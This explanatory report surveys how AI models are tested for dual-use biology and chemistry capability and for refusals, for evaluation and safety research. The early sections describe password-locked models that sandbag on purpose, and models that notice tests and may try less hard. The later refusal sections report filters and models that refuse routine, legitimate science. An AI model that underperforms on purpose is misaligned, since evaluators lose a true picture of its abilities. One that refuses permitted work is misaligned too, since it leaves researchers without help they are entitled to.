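A model that scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. With an ordinary model, a tester would see the score rise from 10% to 50% but would not know how much performance was still hidden. The tester also would not know whether the extra training had uncovered an old skill or taught a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues avoid much of the second problem because they hid the skill themselves.

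Further training recovered nearly all the hidden performance in programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, though the multiple-choice questions took much more training data. The models improved at explaining mistakes in code but still scored well below their results with the password. The method was less reliable when the researchers lacked good sample answers.

This last result matters for tests of hazardous knowledge because good answers are easy to find for programming problems but not for the tasks that worry testers most. A set of correct answers to a weapons task would itself be hazardous, and nobody could write one for a task beyond human ability. The success with programming may therefore overstate what testers could do with those tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that this kind of training does not show how much a model would gain from tools or scaffolding.

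In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something, but the testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had to find out. *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's true ability. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless they received a password. The other team had to identify which models were sandbagging. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to do at least ten percentage points better with the password on at least one task.

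The testers first spent up to 160 person-hours studying the five models without training them, and classified only one correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and misclassified all three honest models as sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours, with training allowed, and classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

The testers were wrong partly because the opposing team had given the honest models strange habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, which made them look suspicious without affecting their test scores. The result shows that competent people can be badly wrong when someone deliberately tries to mislead them, but it comes from one team of testers and a handful of models, so it does not give a general detection rate.

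Training on the task itself restored the full performance of both sandbaggers but also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This would matter a great deal to someone investigating whether a developer had cheated, but it may not matter much for a test of hazardous knowledge, since the tester mainly wants to know what the model can do.

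Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that earlier models of this kind were too easy to unlock for success to prove much, and they have built one that is more resistant. But a model built to resist unlocking may be harder to unlock than one that underperforms naturally. Unlocking it would be impressive, but a failure might only reflect how the model was built.

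### Artificial prompts in place of classified ones

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wanted to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into categories, to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA could not share everything it knew, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations, so they used artificial prompts.

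NNSA staff first spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level the company was allowed to see. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more (over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*), some concerning and some benign. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

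Anthropic reports that in preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and did not flag any benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures measure how well a safeguard works, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons.

If every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed, concerning prompts must have made up about 73% of the total, because missing 5.2% of them gave an overall error rate of 3.8%. With 300 prompts, that would leave only about 80 benign ones. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of benign conversations would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

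Real users rarely ask how to build nuclear weapons, so even a low rate of false alarms could be a serious problem. If ten of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were concerning, a classifier with the reported detection rate would catch nine or ten of them. If it also flagged 1% of the benign conversations, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 false alarms, or roughly a hundred for each concerning conversation.

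Anthropic took the absence of false positives as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussion. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier was already running on a limited amount of Claude traffic by the time of the announcement in August 2025. By then it had wrongly flagged some discussions of nuclear weapons as attempts at misuse, when events in the Middle East brought the weapons into the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these discussions as harmless.

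Anthropic says the classifier still worked well, and it caught concerning prompts from the company's testers, who did not know it was running. But those prompts were deliberately concerning too. The published figures do not measure how often the classifier misses cautiously worded questions from real users. Axios also reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Prompts generated from the same examples tend to be similar, so a good score on them may partly reflect that similarity.

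### What harmless material can miss

Harmless substitutes can give misleading results even when they come from real biology. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, object to the common practice of replacing dangerous bacteria with safer ones in test questions. Less has been published about laboratory work with a tightly controlled bacterium than with a common one, but much more may have been published about its history as a weapon. A test that uses a safe substitute could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's knowledge of the dangerous bacterium.

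The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark is only partly synthetic. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe collecting more than 7,000 candidate prompts for it from web-based prompt generation, exercises in which people played attackers, and existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and prompts that would not reveal uplift, leaving 1,010. One version of the benchmark names particular bacteria and places. The other versions have placeholders for the bacteria, or for both the bacteria and the places, which the tester fills in.

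The placeholders could help settle whether harmless stand-ins give accurate results. A tester could run the same questions with a harmless bacterium and, privately, with a dangerous one. If several models did equally well on both, later tests could use the harmless version with more confidence. Otherwise, the difference in scores would show how much the substitute had distorted the result.

The set has no answer key, which makes it less hazardous but means it takes much more work to use. In a pilot with one model, 15 experts reviewed 942 responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and the likelihood that a user would accept them. Each expert rated about 200 to 400 responses. The researchers had already removed the few responses in which the model mistook the name of a bacterium for Brussels sprouts. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) praises the framework for going beyond factual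 questions but criticises it for lacking a clear scale for how serious each kind of misuse is.

Models may also notice that a scenario is artificial. In the study of planted facts, an ordinary model gave real things a 99.4% chance of being real and well-known fictional things only a 0.2% chance. A famous fictional company is easier to recognise than an invented laboratory, but the result suggests that testers shouldn't count on a model to believe a fictional scenario is real. This could affect tests such as *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which includes 46 fictional high-risk scenarios. A model that recognises a test may be more cautious than usual or try less hard, and the tester may not know which.

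In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) try to limit the problem in tests of coding agents, which write and run software. Their 212 tasks use fake passwords and disposable computer systems, so the agents can do visible damage without hurting anyone. They remove labels and hints that would give away the test. They also pair each task with a version that requires the same work but has no trap. An agent that avoids harm only because it can't do the work will fail this version.

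The twins matter because a model can be capable without being safe. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, completed 92.0% of the harmless twins but caused harm in 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks. Biology testers could use similar pairs to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or is refusing to share it. Someone would still have to check that the two tasks are equally difficult, and a model can recognise a test even after the designers have removed the obvious clues.

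### Choosing between closed and synthetic tests

Closed tests have roughly the opposite strengths to synthetic tests made from harmless material, and the table compares the two. Model-written questions on dual-use biology fall somewhere in between, because they are cheap to produce but may not be safe to publish.

| | Closed tests | Synthetic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Can cover real pathogens and laboratory problems | Often leave out the structure or difficulty of the real task |
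| Safe release | The owner must withhold questions or answers | The owner can usually publish everything |
| Contamination | Low while the questions stay secret | Likely after publication, but new items can replace old ones |
| Reproducibility | Only approved parties can repeat the test | Anyone with the materials can repeat it |
| Cost | High, because experts must write and check the questions | Low per item, though checking items or training special models adds to it |

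Closed tests suit decisions about a particular model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the model scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, close to Nova Premier's 30% and almost double Nova 1.0 Pro's 15%. Virologists averaged 22.1%. Although the test measures only advice, the score shows how the model handles problems that virologists meet in practice, which questions about invented authors could not have shown.

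Part of the expense of a closed test is measuring how well people do on it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI recruited 12 experts with doctorates to answer 52 troubleshooting questions. It used the 80th percentile of their scores, 54%, as the threshold for comparing models. With 12 people, that threshold depends largely on the two or three who did best. A synthetic test with a planted answer needs no human baseline if the researcher only wants to know whether a method recovers that answer.

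Synthetic tests are therefore better for comparing methods. A researcher can try five ways of eliciting a skill on the same locked model and measure what each recovers. Someone with a new unlearning method can try it on TOFU before spending money on tests with real biology. Other researchers can repeat both experiments without asking for access to dangerous material.

The two kinds of test also work well together. Suppose one elicitation method recovers 95% of a hidden programming skill and another recovers 60%. A tester has good reason to use the better method when giving a new model a closed virology test. But she can't conclude that the virology score is 95% of what the model could achieve, because a method that works well on programming problems may work less well on virology.

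## Prompt sets that test whether a model will answer

A virology score does not measure whether a model will answer. For the same reason, in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection interprets its model's chemistry score alongside separate refusal tests.

Testers measure a model's willingness to answer by sending it dangerous requests and counting the refusals. They also include requests that a model ought to answer, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a set of about 1,010 prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt. Each model gets one score for producing risky content and another for refusing harmless requests, and lower is better on both.

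### BioTIER

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to biology. SecureBio's 542 prompts fall into three sets, each with its own rule about who should get an answer.

| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow range of topics with the highest risk | Nobody, except specially vetted researchers who test safeguards |
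| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The testers sent each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers, as a member of the public might, without trying to trick the models. Three small language models then voted on whether each reply contained the substance of what the prompt requested. All three agreed about 96% of the time. A substantive reply counted as an answer even if it included warnings, and a vague reply counted as a refusal.

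On the 398 prompts in the first two sets, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it also refused harmless prompts most often, answering only 76.3% of the third set. Most models answered more than 98% of that set. The strictest models' wrongful refusals were mostly on prompts about risky subjects, which BioTIER includes on purpose. An ordinary biologist would therefore probably see fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

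The score on harmless prompts and the score on prompts that call for a refusal have to stay separate. If SecureBio pooled all 542 prompts, a program that refused everything would score 73%, because 398 of them call for a refusal. GPT-5.5 would have scored lower, at roughly 65% in July 2026, although it answered nearly all the harmless prompts and refused about half of the 398.

Refusal rates can also change quickly. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on the first two sets rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself, but by July nearly all came from a filter outside the model. Gemini still answered almost every harmless prompt, so a developer can evidently make a model refuse a larger share of dangerous requests without making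 it much less useful.

One developer's refusals protect the public only if attackers cannot get answers from another model. The most permissive model in the study answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and at least one of six models, including that one, answered 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that the best closed models are about four months ahead of those that anyone can download. Each of the downloadable models refused fewer than half of these prompts.

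However, BioTIER does not check whether the answers are right. A model that invents a useless procedure gets the same mark as one that gives a correct procedure. A model that knows too little to be specific may give a vague reply and so appear to refuse. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on the information people could get, and plan to score the quality of answers later.

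### Hazards hidden in ordinary-looking tasks

The request in a BioTIER prompt is explicit, but in *BioSecBench-Refusal* an agent may have to inspect a data file to discover that a task is dangerous. Fourteen experts wrote the benchmark's 107 tasks. The 61 routine ones come from published research and often contain alarming words. One involves designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenoms. The other 46 are fictional and look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard.

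The researchers tested 16 configurations, each a model combined with software that lets it use files and tools. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, the opposite of what they should do.

Filters that screen requests before the model sees them caused most of the refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, published by LatchBio, which built the benchmark with American Wetware, concludes that refusals depend on the wording of a request rather than the biology involved. It notes that configurations that refused more of one kind of task also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91.

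General caution could produce the same correlation, since a cautious system would refuse more requests of every kind. The experts also wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, so the reversal is partly a result of the test's design. The result is good evidence that wording can mislead a filter, but it does not show that filters block real scientists more often than real attackers.

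A model that completes a hazardous task may have missed the danger, so this half of the test measures the ability to spot danger as well as willingness to help. The researchers also asked models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were told to do the work. The improvement is small, and it is uncertain because the filters left few cases for the models to judge.

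BioTIER found that most models hardly ever refuse harmless prompts, while some configurations here refused most of the routine tasks. The length of the tasks may explain part of the difference, since a refusal at any step can end the task. If each of ten steps independently had a 5% chance of triggering a refusal, the agent would fail to finish about 40% of the time. The two benchmarks also have different standards for what a model should answer.

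### Chemistry questions with two uses

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 dual-use questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Sehwag gives the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein.

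Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one, an uplift ratio of 1.5.

The models often identified a question as dual-use but answered it anyway. This is not necessarily a mistake, because most people who ask dual-use questions have a legitimate reason, and a chemistry tutor who refused every question with a conceivable misuse could teach very little. It is more worrying that refusals did not follow the balance of risk and benefit. Sehwag expected models to refuse more often when they identified high risk and little benefit, but told FedScoop that "we actually don't see this dependency". Developers therefore cannot assume that a model that identifies a risk will act on it.

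Other chemistry tests have found similarly poor judgement. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) found that many models tended either to refuse harmless chemistry broadly or to answer questions about controlled substances, and that their behaviour varied with how much they reasoned.

DualChem also asked models to rate how serious each possible misuse was, and their ratings matched those of experts only weakly. This matters less if the experts also disagree with one another, because no model can match two chemists who often give the same question very different ratings.

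### Who decides what counts as hazardous

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the BioTIER prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval in three rounds of review. SecureBio developed the three categories with RAND, specialists at MIT and two other organisations. Consensus review makes the labels more reliable, but it can also remove the most difficult cases. For example, three reviewers might vote independently and drop any prompt on which they disagree. They would drop about 14% of clear cases if each had a 95% chance of choosing the same label, and 75% of borderline cases if each was equally likely to choose either label. A model could then do well on the remaining prompts and still handle borderline requests badly.

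BioTIER includes many harmless questions about risky subjects, but its experts had to agree that those questions were harmless. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the labels involve subjective judgement and that some doubtful cases may remain.

BioSecBench-Refusal instead holds that a test of refusal has "no single correct answer". Journals have published research that uses the methods in its routine tasks, so a model that refuses these tasks is stricter than the journals were. The paper does not claim that the tasks are perfectly safe. It labels each one by biosafety level, type of organism and kind of risk, and leaves developers to decide which tasks a model should refuse. Developers could reasonably choose differently for a public chatbot than for a service for verified biologists.

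The standards of BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal can conflict. BioTIER's middle set covers material that models should refuse to explain to the general public. It includes detailed methods for engineering viruses, even though scientists publish papers on such methods. Refusing a request about one of these methods could therefore count as correct on BioTIER and as overly cautious on BioSecBench-Refusal.

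BioTIER's labels can also affect how the public judges models, because SecureBio posts each model's two rates on a website that it updates as new models appear. If a developer decides that anyone may ask about the middle set and trains its model to refuse only the first set, a model that follows this policy perfectly will refuse only 249 of the 398 prompts, or 63%. Readers could easily mistake this deliberate policy for carelessness unless they also see the results for each set.

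Marshall and colleagues hope that developers will adopt the labels as a minimum standard, and they recommend that regulators refer to common benchmarks. A shared standard would make it harder for attackers to find a more permissive model, although they concede that it could also give every developer the same blind spots. It would also give a small group of experts considerable influence over what millions of people can ask, so the reasons for each label deserve wider scrutiny.

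Even with better labels, a vaccine researcher and an attacker can send the same request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that a system that judges such a request only by its content has to choose arbitrarily whether to answer. An attacker can easily invent a respectable reason for asking, so the paper proposes that developers verify users. BioTIER's middle set depends on the same approach. Marshall and colleagues warn that users may share their credentials and that proof of identity does not establish intent.

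A test can also measure how dangerous a response is. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which tests models on computer security, scores a response by how much it reduces the remaining effort needed for an attack. Someone still has to decide how large a reduction is acceptable, but the score at least makes that decision explicit.

### What refusals do to a capability score

Refusals also complicate tests of what a model knows, as they did with the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, refuses 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right. The table shows how its score depends on how the tester treats the 40 refusals.

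| Treatment of the 40 refused questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them all as wrong | 45% |
| Leave them out | 75% |
| Assume the model would have got half of them right | 65% |
| Assume the model would have got all of them right | 85% |

How the tester scores refusals can change which model ranks higher. A second model that answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right scores higher than the first if the tester counts refusals as wrong, but lower if the tester leaves them out.

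An ordinary user of the first model gets 45 correct answers, so 45% is a fair measure of what the product provides. If the model had not refused any questions, it would have answered between 45 and 85 correctly, depending on how many of the 40 refused questions it could answer. A tester who cannot run a version without safeguards should therefore report that the model got 45 right, got 15 wrong and refused 40.

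Testers also define refusals differently. In ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues count a partial answer as a refusal if the agent cites safety concerns. BioTIER would count the same reply as an answer if it contained some of the requested information. Refusal rates from the two tests are therefore not directly comparable.

### Which prompts are public

A list of the 249 requests that experts consider most dangerous would be an attention hazard even without an answer key, which a refusal test does not need. The main designers have therefore released only some of their material or none of it.

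SecureBio shares BioTIER with developers and verified biosecurity researchers on request. The BioSecBench-Refusal team has published two of its 107 tasks and restricts access to the rest, citing accepted practice in biosecurity research. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company withholds the DualChem data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test rather than the skill. Scale AI has released 500 Fortress prompts and keeps others private to prevent contamination. *Forbidden Science* (2025), an earlier test of scientific refusals, came with an open dataset. The test grew partly out of a complaint that Anthropic's restrictions prevented discussion of chemical methods for recycling plastic.

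As with the Virology Capabilities Test, a developer could train a model to refuse the known prompts, which would make it look safer than it is. SecureBio has kept more prompts in reserve to detect this.

SecureBio also withholds the name of one theme in its prompt set. Marshall and colleagues call it only "CA-1", because naming it would show attackers which dangerous subject almost any model will discuss. The theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it.

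## Practical trials with agents and novices

Question sets and refusal tests do not show whether anyone could use an answer. Three studies from 2026 come closer by requiring finished work. In one, AI agents wrote designs and programs that software could check. In another, novices had up to 13 hours to work on a biology problem at a computer. The third was a randomised trial in which novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks.

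### Tasks that software can check

Liu and colleagues, who built ABC-Bench, propose seven principles for biosecurity tests of AI agents:

1. Measure abilities that could help an attacker cause serious harm, while giving away as little hazardous information as possible.
2. Test models as agents, with the tools that people now give them.
3. Cover a diverse range of abilities.
4. Choose tasks that together follow a risk chain.
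5. Score by objective, repeatable methods, preferably with a program that checks what the agent has produced.
6. Make the test quick enough to run on many models.
7. Compare the models with people whose qualifications and working conditions are precisely stated.

Software can check a design or a program, but not how someone handles a flask of cells. The preference for automatic scoring therefore makes benchmarks more likely to test the parts of a risk chain that happen on a computer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can succeed at their tasks largely by writing code.

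In the fragment design task, an agent designs short pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier could make and that would join into a specified longer sequence. In the robot task, it programs a liquid-handling robot, which moves small measured volumes between containers, to join DNA by a standard method. The remaining task concerns the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders, and three of the eight models refused it every time.

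For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of experience programming in Python. These experts had up to five hours for each task, could not use AI, and earned $200 for each task they finished. They spent 175 hours in total. Between nine and 13 experts contributed scores for each task, and their mean scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 out of 1. The table compares the experts with the models on two of the tasks.

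| | Fragment design | Robot program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (refused more than half) | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (refused more than half) | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused more than half) | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Human experts (mean) | 0.33 | 0.20 |

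The scores leave out refused attempts, which makes some of them unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on fragment design, but it refused most attempts. If refusals counted as failures, its score would fall below 0.50. Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks, but some models refused one task entirely and so have no score on it to compare.

The experts' scores also varied widely around their averages. The published percentiles imply that five of the 12 experts scored about 0.75 or more on fragment design, so the other seven must have averaged close to zero. A very low score was therefore enough to beat the median expert.

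Programming may account for much of the spread. The experts made mistakes in both the code and the biology, and a biologist who designs DNA pieces would normally use a dedicated tool or work by hand. Liu and colleagues suspect that their format understated what the experts could do. The models were clearly better than most of these experts at writing programs about biology, but the results do not show how they would compare if the experts could work in their usual way.

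### Three runs on a real robot

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's program would work in a laboratory. They used OpenAI's o4-mini-high and a commercial kit for joining DNA, with the harmless DNA that manufacturers supply to test such kits. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, photographs of the robot's work surface and a description of what each container held. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program, which the assistant did not edit. When the robot's software rejected the program, the assistant passed on the error message, and the model consistently corrected the mistake on its next try.

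The researchers confirmed by sequencing that all three runs produced the intended DNA. Three runs are too few to establish a high success rate, since a method that works half the time would still have a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three. The procedure was also routine, with clear instructions, and a person still had to prepare the robot and handle the DNA afterwards.

The model still did better in the laboratory than it had on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues think the error messages were the reason. On the benchmark, the model had access to a simulator but did not always check its work thoroughly, whereas in the laboratory the assistant sent faulty programs back until one ran. The robot did the pipetting, so these runs are a poor guide to what a person could achieve by hand.

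### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports how novices did on eight tests with and without models ("in silico" means on a computer). Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. Everyone could search the web, and participants with models could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

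The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Whenever a model helps, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the chances themselves. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift ratio of roughly 3.5. The table gives the results for four of the tests.

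| Test | Novices without models | Novices with models | Uplift ratio | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31.0% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | – |

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models outscored virologists without them. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the virologists had at most 30. A virologist with the same time and models might have done much better than either group. The same ten novices supplied all the written answers, so the results depend heavily on how those ten people happened to work.

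Novices using models often scored lower than a model alone. They scored 25.3% on a molecular biology test, against 49.2% for a model, and 42.2% on LAB-Bench, against 60.5%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7%. o3 had scored 43.8% when SecureBio tested it on the full set of questions, so a novice who copied o3's answers would probably have done better.

The participants' notes suggest why they did not simply copy the models' answers. About 83% of the records from people with models mention an attempt to verify what a model had told them, and 52% express doubt about which model's answer to trust. Their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since they averaged only about 45% when they said they were 100% confident. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Someone who defers completely on a written test gets the model's own score, but in a laboratory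 she would still have to carry out the advice.

Novices with models clearly outscored the models alone on only one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The novices scored 27.8%, while the best model scored 21.1%. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. The result is weak evidence, because participants had found some of the questions online and the study used only 18 questions from this test, with one participant for each.

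Models gave no advantage on Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in several parts. Everyone received the published paper on which the exercise was based, and the researchers suspect that this meant participants didn't need a model to help find it. If they are right, some of the uplift on other tests may come from finding the right source, and people who already have the source would gain less. But only about 15 people attempted the exercise, and the instructions accidentally left out part of one question.

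The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. This figure comes from a language model's coding of the participants' notes, so anyone who met a refusal but did not mention it would count as having had no difficulty. The published percentages for people with models fit a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the study, so each unit may be one person's work on one test.

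### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could turn a model's advice into laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models. Most participants were undergraduates, about half studied biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They attended 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

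Participants worked without human guidance. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those assigned to use AI had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone received four hours of training in using models before random assignment.

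The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used only harmless materials and were not linked into a single project. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants also had to measure small volumes accurately and determine the concentration of an RNA sample.

The researchers chose their main measure before the work began, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer, or were brief. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say it had no authority over the design.

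Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Dividing 5.2 by 6.6 gives an uplift ratio of about 0.8. Taken at face value, this would mean that models made novices slightly less likely to succeed.

### What four successes against five can settle

There were so few successes that three more in the model group would have raised the ratio from 0.8 to about 1.4. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Even if models doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, from 5% to 10%, about one in twelve trials of this size would find fewer successes with models than without.

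The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while a separate survey of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance. To reach that for a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as this one had.

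More people completed the individual tasks, although the estimates are still imprecise.

| Task | Uplift ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Four of the five ratios favour the models, but every interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task, in which 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was statistically significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having tested several tasks,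 so this result is only suggestive.

Since 55.3% of participants grew cells successfully without models, even a model that guaranteed success would raise the success rate only 1.8-fold. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, so they are fairer for comparing tasks with different baselines. The odds ratio for growing cells was about 1.8, less than half the overall figure of 4.16 from the study of novices at a computer.

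### Partial progress

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis that allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimate that models multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.42 on a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. From the same analysis, they put the probability that models help at all at 85.5%.

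This estimate makes better use of the data than comparing four successes with five, but it depends on more assumptions. The analysis uses results from tasks that many people completed to improve its estimates for tasks that few did, which is reasonable only if models affect the different tasks in related ways. The researchers chose this analysis because the planned one had proved uninformative.

An uplift of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks would raise the chance of completing all three by a factor of almost 2.9, so even a small uplift on a single task can matter. The trial does not support an increase that large, because the same analysis puts the uplift for completing all three core tasks at only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that models seem not to have helped people finish the DNA assembly task.

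Many people who failed a task had still completed part of it. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, at 21 of them, a larger share of the model group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are not independent. In a separate analysis of each task, the estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

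Partial progress is no use to an attacker who gives up, but an attacker with more than eight weeks might finish. The trial cannot show how many participants would have finished with more time.

### Why question scores may not carry over

The two studies of novices used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain why uplift was much larger on computer tasks than in the laboratory.

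One explanation is tacit knowledge, which a model cannot easily teach in writing. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. But tacit knowledge does not explain everything, since more than half of the participants without models grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Far fewer people in either group assembled DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials.

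Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises an analysis of the participants' transcripts by Christopher Rodriguez and colleagues, carried out with RAND and published by SecureBio. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues noticed the same problem in the DNA assembly task, where models often produced the wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to request the correct ones.

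Models that outscored virologists could still give a lot of bad advice, partly because even o3 got more than half the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test wrong under its strict marking. Errors also accumulate, so advice that is right 90% of the time will be right on ten decisions in a row only about 35% of the time.

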